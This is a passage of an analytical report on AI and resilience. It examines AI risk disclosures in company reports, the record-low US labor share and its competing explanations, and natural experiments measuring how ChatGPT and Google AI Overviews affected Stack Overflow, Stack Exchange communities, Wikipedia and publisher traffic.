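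The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found a similar rise in American company filings, from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Neither figure measures harm or exposure. A company may start mentioning AI because it now depends on it, or because its lawyers noticed competitors mentioning it.

Jaworski and Sutton call a disclosure substantive if it explains how the harm could happen and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Only 4.3% of the 2025 British reports had AI risk disclosure that met this standard. Most of the rest named an area of risk, such as regulation, without explaining what might go wrong or what the company was doing about it.

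The model tagged passages as describing actual harm in only seven of the 9,821 reports, and when Jaworski and Sutton read them, only four reports described real incidents that AI had caused. They think the low count almost certainly reflects where companies report incidents rather than how often incidents happen. A company may also fail to recognize AI's part in an incident, consider the damage too small to mention, or worry that disclosure would invite a lawsuit.

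A company's silence is better evidence that it had no serious AI incident if it would probably have disclosed one. Suppose 20% of companies had such an incident last year. If 90% of those would disclose it, only about 2% of the silent companies had one, so silence is reassuring. If only 2% would disclose it, 19.7% of the silent companies had one, which is so close to the 20% rate for all companies that silence is almost useless as evidence.

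When a company's report doesn't mention AI risk, the omission is ambiguous for similar reasons. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from London's main market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% of those from AIM, its market for smaller companies, which has lighter governance rules. The omission is more worrying among data infrastructure companies, because other companies depend on them to keep running. More than half of their reports described using AI, but 18 of 20, a small sample, did not mention it as a risk.

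The reports also partly show how much companies depend on the same AI suppliers. Microsoft appeared as an AI supplier in 98 of the 2025 reports, Google in 47 and Amazon in 42. If many companies rely on one supplier, an outage there could disrupt them all at once. But only 19.2% of the reports mentioned any AI supplier, so the true concentration could be much higher or lower. If companies had to name the suppliers they could not operate without, a missing name would be much better evidence that a company does not depend on that supplier.

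Researchers could measure the disclosure rate directly by collecting AI incidents from court records, regulators and incident databases, then checking how many appeared in the annual reports of the companies involved. This would still miss incidents that nobody had made public. The results would also be delayed, because annual reports come out after the financial year they cover. Most of those published in 2023, for example, covered financial years that had ended in 2022.

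## The falling labor share of income

National economic statistics are published much sooner than companies' annual reports. One of these statistics is the labor share, the part of economic output or income that workers receive as wages and benefits. On November 5, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the American labor share for July to September at 53.0%, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. It was about 63% for much of the postwar period. Such a large decline could affect resilience, and AI is an obvious possible cause.

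### From wages to buffers

Most working-age households live mainly on their pay and save from it. In the United States, payroll taxes also fund public pensions, unemployment insurance and hospital care for older people. Wage earners tend to spend more of each extra dollar than large shareholders do, so their pay supports much of the demand that keeps businesses open. If AI moved income from wages to profits, a family might have less saved when a job ended, and the government might have less money to help.

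Workers' total pay can rise even when the labor share falls. If an economy grows from 1,000 to 1,200 while the labor share falls from 60% to 53%, total pay rises from 600 to 636, so workers could save more than before.

Something similar has happened in the United States. By the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits per hour in nonfarm businesses were 10.8% above their 2017 level after inflation, and workers worked 5.9% more hours. Total real pay had therefore risen by about 17%, even though the labor share had fallen from about 56.5% to 53.0%. Workers would have received about 7% more if they had kept their 2017 share of the same output.

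That is only partly reassuring. The labor share includes chief executives' bonuses as well as caseworkers' wages, so total pay could rise while most families saved less.

The cost of a shock may also grow with the economy. In the example, a payroll tax of 12% raises 72 at first and 76 later. If the pensions and hospital care it funds become 20% more expensive, like everything else in the economy, they cost 86, which is 10 more than the tax raises. A government could close the gap by taxing profits, so whether the falling labor share weakens public finances depends partly on tax law.

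Profits are a buffer too. A firm with high profits can lose a tenth of its sales and still keep its staff, if it has not already paid those profits out to shareholders.

A more awkward problem with using the labor share as a warning sign is that it can improve just as people are losing their jobs. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) found that in most cycles before 2000, the share rose during the recession and fell during the recovery. Profits usually drop faster than pay when a recession begins. A one-year change in the labor share is therefore very weak evidence about resilience. A decline over decades is more informative, but the World Risk Poll's question about savings is still a better measure of households' buffers.

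### The record and its revisions

The labor share of income stayed close to 63% through the late twentieth century. According to the New York Fed, it began a sustained decline in the early 2000s, dropped sharply around the 2008 financial crisis, and then stabilized in the 2010s. After the pandemic it fell again, to 1.6 percentage points below its previous level.

The recent figures are confusing because the Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps revising them. The last column below converts the revised index in the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* to percentages by setting the latest quarter at 53.0%.

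| Quarter | Labor share as first reported | Next report | Estimate in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 53.8% | | about 53.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 54.1% | 53.7% | about 54.0% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.9% | 52.8% | about 53.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% | due December 8 | 53.0% |

Fortune (2026) reported a labor share of 53.8% as a record low in January. In May, Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reported the higher figure of 54.1% as a record low. Both reports were right at the time, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised the earlier quarter upward in between. Quartz (2026) reported the cut to 53.7% in June. The same thing happened in the autumn, when the Bureau gave 52.8% for the second quarter in September and 53.0% was the lowest level ever two months later.

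These revisions are small compared with a ten-point decline, but they would matter a good deal if a government tied money to the labor share, as Siddarth and Zaremba suggest one might. Suppose Congress had promised households a dividend for any quarter in which the share fell below 53%. The first estimate for the second quarter would have triggered a payment in August, but by November the estimate was above 53%, so the payment would have been a mistake. The annual revision in September changed figures as far back as 2021.

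### Which workers and whose income

Other published figures differ because they cover different parts of the economy. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data reported in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income covers all income earned in the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of gross domestic product (GDP), and leaves out government, nonprofits and households. News reports often blur this difference. GDN Online, for example, described the Bureau's figure as a share of GDP.

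The two measures also treat the self-employed differently. A café owner's income is partly a wage for serving coffee and partly a profit from owning the café, and no record separates the two. The Bureau assumes that owners earn the same hourly wage as employees in their sector and adds that amount to labor income, while the Commerce Department's figure includes only employees' pay.

A made-up economy with a total income of 100 shows how much the choice of method matters. Its businesses produce 80, pay their employees 38, and have self-employed owners whose work the Bureau would value at 4. Government and nonprofits pay their employees 12. For the same economy, the Bureau's method gives a labor share of (38 + 4)/80, or 52.5%, and the Commerce Department's gives (38 + 12)/100, or 50%.

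If US workers receive less than half of income in 2026, it would be the first such year since 1929, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* puts their share at 49.5%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports this correctly. International Business Times wrote that the United States was on track for its first such year since records began in 1929, which wrongly implies that the share was not below half in 1929.

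The recent fall in the labor share is probably not caused by errors in estimating the labor income of self-employed people, such as café owners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* doesn't need that estimate, because it tracks the share that goes to employees of corporations outside finance. At the end of 2025, that share was about 4% below its 2017 level, almost the same decline as in the wider series.

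### Within industries or between them

The national labor share can fall even if no industry changes how it divides its income. Hospitals and schools spend most of their money on staff, while mines and oil fields spend a much larger share on equipment. If output shifts from industries like hospitals and schools to industries like mining and oil, the national labor share falls.

Economists use a shift-share decomposition to separate the decline in the labor share that happened within industries from the decline due to movement between industries. For the first part, they multiply each industry's change in labor share by its average weight in output and add up the results. For the second, they multiply each industry's change in weight by its average labor share and add up those results.

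Suppose two industries each make half of all output, with labor shares of 70% and 50%. Later, the first makes 40% of output with a labor share of 68%, and the second makes 60% with a labor share of 48%.

| | Weight in output | Labor share | Within, in points | Between, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First industry | 50% → 40% | 70% → 68% | 0.45 × −2 = −0.9 | 0.69 × −10 = −6.9 |
| Second industry | 50% → 60% | 50% → 48% | 0.55 × −2 = −1.1 | 0.49 × +10 = +4.9 |
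| Whole economy | | 60% → 56% | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The total falls by four points, two within industries and two between them.

The New York Fed applied this method to fourteen major sectors over three periods, 1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024. In all three, the labor share fell because of declines within sectors, and shifts between sectors contributed little or nothing. The pandemic initially moved a lot of activity between sectors, but most of that shift soon faded. The labor share jumped when the pandemic began, declined modestly and then flattened out, much as it had in recessions before 2000. The Fed's economists concluded that the post-pandemic fall was not a distinct new phenomenon.

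This is good evidence against the idea that AI transformed the labor share in 2023 or 2024. It is weaker evidence about the present, because the decomposition ends in 2024. The decomposition also includes only wages and salaries, not benefits.

A fall in the labor share within industries could have many causes. It would happen if AI replaced accountants in every industry. It would also happen if shoppers moved from small stores that spend 70% of their income on staff to a giant retailer that spends 40%, even if neither changed its own share, because the decomposition counts both as retail.

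### Seven rival explanations

One explanation for the falling labor share is that equipment became cheaper, so firms bought more of it and relied less on workers. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) compared countries and found larger declines where the price of investment goods had fallen further. It attributed roughly half of the global decline to these falling prices. This explanation works only if firms can replace workers with equipment fairly easily. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) estimated that American manufacturers cannot, in which case cheaper equipment should have raised the labor share in American manufacturing.

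Automation is a separate explanation from cheaper equipment, although people often confuse the two. A self-driving truck takes over the driver's task, while a cheaper ordinary truck helps the driver do it. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation always lowers labor's share of what an industry produces, while new tasks for people raise it. They estimate that in the United States, automation sped up and new tasks appeared more slowly in the three decades after 1987. But they infer much of this from changes in the labor share itself, so their estimates are only partly independent evidence that automation lowered it.

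The labor share may also have fallen because a few very productive firms took over their markets. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that much of the American decline came from sales moving to firms that already had low labor shares. The typical firm's labor share changed much less. This fits the New York Fed's result well, because the sales moved between firms in the same industry.

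Labor's share may also be falling because firms have raised their markups, the amount they charge above cost. If a product costs 100 to make, including 66 in wages, labor gets 60% of the price when the firm charges 110 and 55% when it charges 120. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that the average American markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61%. Economists disagree about the size of this increase. *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (Traina, 2018) found a much smaller one after counting marketing and management among firms' costs.

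Globalization could have lowered the labor share by moving the most labor-intensive work abroad. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) found that the share fell more in industries facing more import competition. If that pattern held across the whole economy, it would explain 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points by which the payroll share had fallen in 25 years.

Workers may have become less able to get a share of the profits. In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020), Stansbury and Summers estimate that the extra pay workers get from unions, large firms and profitable industries fell from 12% of corporate income in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s. Elsby and colleagues considered the evidence on unions inconclusive.

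The last explanation is partly an accounting matter. An American doctor who owns a practice can often lower the tax bill by taking income as business profit instead of salary. Recorded pay then falls, although the work is the same and the change doesn't shrink anyone's savings. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) attributes about a third of the decline in the corporate labor share since 1978 to the growth of businesses taxed in this way.

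### Why the estimates do not add up

Studies attribute half of the decline in the labor share to cheaper equipment, 85% to imports and a third to owners' pay. These estimates add up to 168%, before counting automation, superstar firms, markups or bargaining power. The sum is meaningless because the estimates cover different countries, years and definitions of the labor share, but they would still explain more than the whole decline if they all covered the same ones. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, conclude that the studies collectively explain the decline many times over.

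One reason is that the explanations overlap. A retailer might invest in better software, undercut its rivals, grow much larger and then raise its markup. Researchers studying technology, superstar firms and markups could each correctly attribute the resulting fall in the labor share to the cause they study. As with the benefits office that had both a budget cut and new software, causes that work together can each be blamed for the same harm.

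Grossman and Oberfield also warn about estimates that compare industries or regions, which have the same problem with spillovers as the comparison of towns. If laid-off factory workers accept lower pay in industries that don't compete with imports, such a comparison misses part of the national effect of imports.

In *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2024), Karabarbounis documents continuing declines in the labor share in the United States, in other countries and across various industries. He discusses markups, concentration and globalization as related trends that might share a cause with the decline. The declines in other countries count against purely American explanations. A quirk of American tax law, for example, may well account for part of the American decline, but it can't explain declines elsewhere.

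Economists have spent many years studying the fall in the labor share since 2000, with far better data than anyone has on AI, and they still disagree about its causes. This is a reason for some modesty in attributing changes in the labor share to AI.

### The conditions under which AI would lower the share

Whether cheaper AI lowers the labor share depends on how readily firms replace workers with it, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5 and AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use about 0.5% more AI per worker. The price falls by more than the quantity rises, so firms spend less on AI relative to their wage bill and labor's share goes up. If the elasticity is 1.5, they use about 1.5% more AI per worker, and labor's share goes down because relative spending on AI rises. In general, cheaper AI lowers labor's share when the elasticity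 is above 1, in which case AI and labor are called gross substitutes.

In the simplest model, labor receives 60% of an economy's income and the owners of AI the other 40%. When the price of AI halves relative to wages, the ratio of AI spending to wages is multiplied by 0.5^(1 − elasticity of substitution).

| Elasticity | AI used per worker | AI spending relative to wages | New labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
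| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | 68.0% |
| 1.0 | × 2.00 | × 1.00 | 60.0% |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | 51.5% |

The same fall in price can raise the labor share by eight points or lower it by more than eight, depending on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Oberfield and Raval's estimates for American manufacturing as a whole were between 0.5 and 0.7, which would put AI in the first row, but they cover factories and ordinary equipment. A program that drafts letters for a caseworker may well have a low elasticity, because someone still has to decide the claim. If a later version also decides the claim, the elasticity could be much higher, so an estimate from 2023 might be badly out of date.

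The elasticity condition concerns AI getting cheaper at what it already does, so it also leaves out the automation that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, in which AI takes over tasks that people used to do. Such automation can lower labor's share even with an elasticity below 1, unless enough new work for people appears elsewhere. The model also assumes that firms earn no profit from market power. If AI helps the largest firms dominate their markets, higher markups could lower labor's share even if workers are hard to replace.

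### AI came late to the decline

According to the Bureau's figures, the labor share fell from around 63% to about 56.5% by 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. Generative AI therefore played no part in this drop, which makes up roughly two-thirds of the whole decline. Earlier software and industrial robots may have contributed, but their effect is part of an older debate about automation.

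The timing of later changes doesn't fit the AI explanation much better. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, employees' share of gross domestic income fell from 53.0% in 2021 to 51.7% in 2022. ChatGPT came out too late that year to cause the drop. Over the next two years, as millions of people began using chatbots, the share fell by only 0.3 points, to 51.4%.

The case that AI is deepening the decline rests on the labor share falling to 50.9% in 2025 and 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, just as AI systems became able to do longer tasks on their own. Profits have also risen sharply in industries that sell AI or its equipment. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) reports that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics and 270% in the information industry, while the economy grew by 53.5% before adjusting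 for inflation. Profits rose even more in fossil fuels, by 590%, and AI probably doesn't explain most of that increase.

The labor share equals labor cost per unit of output divided by the price of that unit, so it falls whenever prices rise faster than unit labor costs. If AI were letting firms produce more and more with the same staff, unit labor costs should grow more slowly. The Bureau's figures for nonfarm businesses do not show this slowdown.

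| Period | Unit labor costs | Price of output | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, annual average | +2.0% | +2.1% | −0.1% |
| 2025, annual average | +1.9% | +2.4% | −0.5% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | +2.4% | +4.1% | −1.6% |

Unit labor costs rose slightly faster in the latest year than before, so the steeper fall in the labor share came entirely from higher prices. Output per hour grew by 2.1% that year, less than the 3.2% in 2024, so there is no sign here of AI suddenly speeding up productivity growth.

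Most of the latest drop in the labor share happened in the second quarter of 2026. Output prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0% that quarter. Consumer prices rose at a rate of 5.3%, or 3.6% excluding food and energy, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Corporate profits grew by $400.9 billion, after growing by $74.4 billion the quarter before. An energy price shock would produce this pattern, because an oil company's income jumps when oil prices rise, while its payroll barely changes.

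The third quarter looks more like the expected effect of AI. At annual rates, price growth slowed to 2.0%, productivity grew 3.6%, and hourly pay rose only 2.9%, so unit labor costs fell. But this is a single quarter of preliminary data, and productivity had grown even faster in the middle of 2025 before slowing.

AI may be contributing to the decline, but these statistics do not show that it is, and its contribution could be close to zero. Even a large contribution would not show that society had become less resilient. The labor share falls when a chipmaker earns enormous profits selling equipment for data centers, even if nobody loses a job or any pay, and it also falls when an insurer dismisses half its claims staff, leaving some of them to live on their savings.

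### Data that would settle it

The most useful data would track individual firms' annual AI spending, payroll and value added, starting before they adopted AI. Kharazian's payments data cover AI spending by Ramp's customers, and tax records cover much of the rest, but the two would have to be linked. If AI is displacing labor, payroll should fall relative to value added after adoption, and fall further in firms that give AI more of the work. If superstar firms are responsible, most firms' labor shares should stay the same while sales shift to the largest firms.

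Such records should also track payments to AI suppliers. When an insurer replaces staff with an AI service, the subscription counts as the supplier's output, so part of the effect appears in a different industry. A study of insurers alone would miss that part, and a shift-share decomposition would record it as a movement between industries.

To estimate the elasticity, researchers need changes in the price of AI that are unrelated to a firm's own plans, such as a supplier suddenly halving its prices for some customers. They could then see whether those customers cut their payrolls, kept the same staff and did more, or hired people to handle the extra business. Researchers would also need to separate pay from profit in owner-managers' incomes, since a consultant who uses AI to replace two employees may report all the resulting income as profit.

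Data already being collected will provide some evidence about what caused the drop in the labor share in the second quarter of 2026. If an energy shock caused most of it, the labor share should recover as energy prices fall. The New York Fed could also extend its decomposition through 2026, using narrower industries than its fourteen sectors, to check whether the latest decline is concentrated in oil, in technology or in the offices where people use AI most.

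None of this would measure workers' financial buffers. That would require linking the firm records to workers' bank balances before and after their employers adopted AI, and calculating how many months of rent the lower-paid half could cover.

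## Natural experiments on knowledge sites and news

Changes in the labor share are hard to attribute to AI partly because AI spread through the economy without a single start date. Some websites can provide clearer evidence. Their exposure to AI changed within days, when a company released an AI product or moderators banned one, and public records show what users did before and after.

### What makes an event usable

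A natural experiment requires a change in exposure to AI that is both sharp and unrelated to the outcome. Google's launch of AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many of its search results, comes close. Google introduced them in the United States in May 2024 but only began introducing them in the European Union in early 2025. The delay was presumably unrelated to Wikipedia readership there.

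Researchers usually analyze such events with difference-in-differences, which assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the event. There are several ways to check this parallel-trends assumption. An event study estimates the gap between the groups for each week or month, relative to the gap just before the event. The estimates for earlier periods should be near zero. A placebo test moves the event to a false, earlier date, where the method should find no effect. Researchers can also calculate how far the trends would have to diverge before the result disappeared.

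Passing these checks makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it, because something else could have happened to one of the groups in the same week.

### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares its weekly posts from January 2022 to May 2023 with those on four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users lived mainly in countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two covered university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at.

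Activity on the five sites followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release. In the six months after, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the others. The gap widened as more people started using ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023.

The comparison group matters because Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT's release. Its weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, then to 40,000 in the six months after the release. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 26% fewer questions with accepted answers after the release than before it, and attributed the decline in activity to ChatGPT. But a before-and-after count also includes any decline that would have happened without ChatGPT.

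Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some users away from the comparison sites too. But the estimate could also be too high. Stack Overflow effectively banned posts written by ChatGPT within a week of ChatGPT's release, and the estimate includes any effect of that ban and of any other trouble that only Stack Overflow had that winter.

For resilience, which users posted less matters more than how many posts were lost. Posts by people who had posted between 1 and 100 times before fell by a little over a fifth relative to the comparison sites. Posts fell by 15% among experts, who had posted more than 100 times, and by 8% among first-time posters. Experienced and expert users cut back more on answers than on questions, so the site lost some of its ability to answer questions as well as some of the demand for answers.

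Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) used a different method in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe it, that study found a similar overall decline, of roughly 20% within 15 weeks, but differed in finding a sharp fall in posts by newcomers. The disagreement is unresolved, and it matters because a site that loses its experts has trouble immediately, while one that loses its newcomers may look healthy for years before it runs short of experts.

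The evidence on quality is also mixed. Users' votes on posts hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that good questions disappeared along with bad ones. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarizes later work by Helic and colleagues, which found that the remaining questions were longer and harder. If chatbots now handle the easy questions, the drop in posts overstates the loss of useful knowledge. But harder questions need experts to answer them, and experts were answering less.

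Stack Overflow's weekly posts had fallen to about 30,000 by May 2024. Del Rio-Chanona's team did not extend their estimate to that date because the comparison sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI. By then, people in Russia and China could use capable models, and the models had become much better at mathematics.

A count of posts doesn't measure resilience directly. A programmer who gets a correct answer from a chatbot loses nothing at the time, but other people can't find or correct that answer as they could if it were posted publicly. A better measure would be how long programmers take to produce a correct public answer to a new problem, such as the PHP flaws of October 2026.

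### Communities that banned AI answers

*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) did measure speed. It compared Stack Exchange communities that had banned AI-generated content with communities that had not. Stack Exchange is a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer communities, including Stack Overflow, on subjects from technology to the arts. By April 2023, 18 of them had introduced bans, on different dates. Matching the two groups on characteristics such as age, subject and number of questions left 15 communities with bans and 85 without.

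The bans reduced AI content without eliminating it. A detection program flagged 3.6% of about 230,000 answers as AI-generated. Before the bans, the rate was similar in both groups of communities. Afterwards, it fell sharply in those with bans and rose slightly in the others.

People who ask questions on Stack Exchange can mark one answer as accepted. Ma's team measured efficiency as the share of questions that got an accepted answer within eight hours.

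| Effect of the ban | All communities | Science and technology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per week | +13% | No clear change | About +25% |
| Answers per question | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Accepted answer within eight hours | −3.3 points | No clear change | −6.7 points |

Ma and colleagues call the ban double-edged because it attracted more questions but made a quick, satisfactory answer less likely. Only about 16% of questions got an accepted answer that fast, so the drop of 3.3 percentage points is a relative decline of about a fifth. A community with 100 questions and 16 quick solutions a week would have 113 questions and about 15 quick solutions under the ban.

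Their explanation is that people asking about subjects like culture or daily life particularly value answers from other people, so the bans made those communities more attractive. But the people answering could no longer use AI to draft replies quickly. Questions and answers also became longer and more personal after the bans, so some of the delay may reflect harder questions and more careful answers, which would not be a loss.

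The main weakness is that communities chose whether to ban AI, and those with the most trouble from it may have banned it soonest. The matched groups had similar rates of AI content before the bans, which reduces this concern. The study also begins only at ChatGPT's release, which leaves very little time to check for parallel trends in the communities that banned AI earliest. The results held when Ma's team excluded these communities.

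Stack Overflow's own ban may have had a different effect. According to Ma and colleagues, an earlier study by Wang and Zheng found that questions and answers both declined after a ban in communities dominated by Stack Overflow. If the ban did reduce activity, it may have caused part of the fall that del Rio-Chanona's team attributed to ChatGPT.

The bans show that a community can attract more questions and maintain its number of answers per question while responding more slowly. They do not show how these communities would work in a world without AI, because users could still ask ChatGPT directly. The data cover only about four months, so it is unclear whether volunteers would have caught up or unanswered questions would have kept accumulating.

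### Wikipedia's readers and editors

*Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026) reports that Wikipedia's page views have fallen by 9% since 2016, while the internet has grown by 83%. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, blames chatbots and search summaries for a recent drop in human visitors. It warns that fewer visits may lead to fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found a slight decline in views of some scientific topics in the second half of 2024 but did not determine whether AI was connected to it.

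In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) looked for a causal effect of ChatGPT on Wikipedia by comparing articles. They took about 2,200 popular articles created since 2020 and had GPT-3.5, the main model behind ChatGPT in 2023, write an encyclopedia entry for each title. The closer the generated entry was to the real article, the more easily ChatGPT could replace that article for readers. The articles that GPT-3.5 matched poorly served as the comparison group.

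After ChatGPT's release, closely matched articles in their first six months lost about 29,000 views a month relative to poorly matched ones. They also lost about seven edits a month, but that result was statistically weak. Articles older than ten months showed no clear effect on edits.

These losses are relative, because views of the closely matched articles barely changed while views of the others rose. The result therefore depends on the assumption that views of both groups would have risen without ChatGPT. That assumption may not hold. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the poorly matched group probably included many articles about later events, and a busy year for news would have raised their traffic anyway.

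Wikipedia's loss of editors started long before ChatGPT. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, traced nearly 25 years of activity on English Wikipedia. Editing peaked around 2007. By 2025 the number of people editing articles each month had fallen by 69%, and the number discussing the site's policies by 78%. In most areas of the site, the most active 1% of editors did a growing share of the work. Reeves and colleagues point out that this makes Wikipedia more vulnerable, because losing a few core editors could disrupt a lot of work.

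When ChatGPT came out, edits to policy pages fell by 22% relative to article edits, and edits to policy discussions fell by 25%. At the same time, more newcomers joined discussions about articles. There was little sign that any of these changes lasted.

This is less reassuring than it seems because the comparison group was article editing, which ChatGPT could also have affected. If ChatGPT had reduced every kind of editing by a fifth, the comparison would have shown no effect. English Wikipedia decided in March 2026 to block AI-generated content, so researchers may now be able to run a better test by comparing it with any language editions that still allow such content.

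### AI summaries in search results

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) provide the best causal evidence on Wikipedia's readers in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. They used the staggered launch of AI Overviews to compare search-engine visits to about 500,000 English articles with those to the same articles in German. The table shows average monthly search visits per article.

| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Later visits ÷ earlier visits |
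|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | 0.843 |
| German | 624 | 557 | 0.892 |

Visits to the English articles fell by almost 16%, while visits to the German ones, which had no AI Overviews, fell by 11%. The English articles therefore lost about 5.5% relative to the German ones (0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945). A separate comparison with French articles gave a loss of 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that AI Overviews reduce search visits to English Wikipedia by about 100 million a month.

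About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss came from American readers, their search visits fell by around 14%. Their actual decline was probably smaller, because Google extended AI Overviews to other countries during the same period.

The study passed its main checks. The languages did not drift apart significantly before the launch, and a placebo test that moved the launch to March 2024 found no effect. The result is only moderately robust to diverging trends. It would hold if the trends diverged by up to 40% of the largest change seen before the launch for German, or 35% for French, but a divergence as large as that earlier change would leave the effect in doubt.

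The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a loss of 16.5%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (May 2026) cited a loss of about 15% from an earlier version of the study, roughly three times the current estimate.

A randomized experiment doesn't need the parallel-trends assumption. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in early 2026 who agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. Over 95% of participants said they noticed no change or were unsure.

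Searches that triggered a summary led to an average of 0.38 clicks on ordinary results when people saw the summary and 0.61 when the extension hid it, so the summary reduced clicks by 38%. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no summary, as expected. Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches, which implies a loss of around 16% of clicks across all searches. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page.

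Hiding the summaries did not change how satisfied people were with their searches or how often they searched. *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026) describes a second experiment, by Wang, Gleason and colleagues. According to its title, that experiment also found fewer visits to publishers and no better experience for users.

Google disputes that referrals, the visits a search engine sends to other sites, are the right measure, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). Google has also argued that summaries direct people to more useful pages. The experiment in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen) offers some evidence against that, because people who clicked after seeing a summary spent no longer on the sites they visited and were no more engaged than other visitors.

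Earlier observational data also linked summaries to fewer clicks. Fortune (2025) reported a Pew Research Center finding that 8% of users clicked an ordinary link when a summary appeared, half the rate without one. Those figures alone could not establish that summaries caused the difference, because Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions that need no further reading. That possible bias made little difference in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. People who saw Google's normal results clicked 40% less on searches with a summary than on searches without one, close to the 38% effect the experiment attributed to summaries.

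Publishers report much larger losses. Google referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Chartbeat data in Abu-Fadel (2026), *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*. The media company Ziff Davis reported a fall of about 37% in organic Google referrals (Southern's *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told Britain's competition authority that its click-through rates had dropped by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel's *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*, 2026). That figure is DMG Media's worst case, and the company has an interest in how the authority regulates Google.

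AI Overviews probably do not explain the whole 40%. Based on the experiment's figures, going from no summaries to a summary on every search would reduce clicks by 38%, and summaries were already common in July 2025. Either the summaries hurt these publishers more than the average site, or something else contributed, such as people asking a chatbot instead of searching.

### Lost visits and lost resilience

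None of these studies shows that people are worse informed. Someone who reads a correct summary still gets the answer. Summaries could make an information system more resilient if they gave people another way to find things out. But AI Overviews often draw on Wikipedia, so if Wikipedia's articles got worse, the summaries might too.

If Google's summaries stopped working, readers could return to Wikipedia the same day and the articles would still be there, but experienced editors would take years to replace. The number of experienced editors is a better indicator of resilience than page views because it changes slowly and limits how much disruption Wikipedia can handle.

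For AI to weaken Wikipedia in this way, fewer visits would have to lead to fewer editors, and fewer editors to more uncorrected errors. There is good evidence that AI Overviews reduce visits. It is plausible that fewer visits lead to less editing, since Reeves and colleagues cite research that found a relationship between Wikipedia's readership and the number of contributors, but the direct evidence from Lyu and colleagues is weak. None of these studies measured whether errors last longer.

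Three measurements would help.

- **Active editors**, counted by experience and by how much of the work the busiest 1% do. A steady total could hide the loss of the people who know how to settle disputes or spot a hoax.
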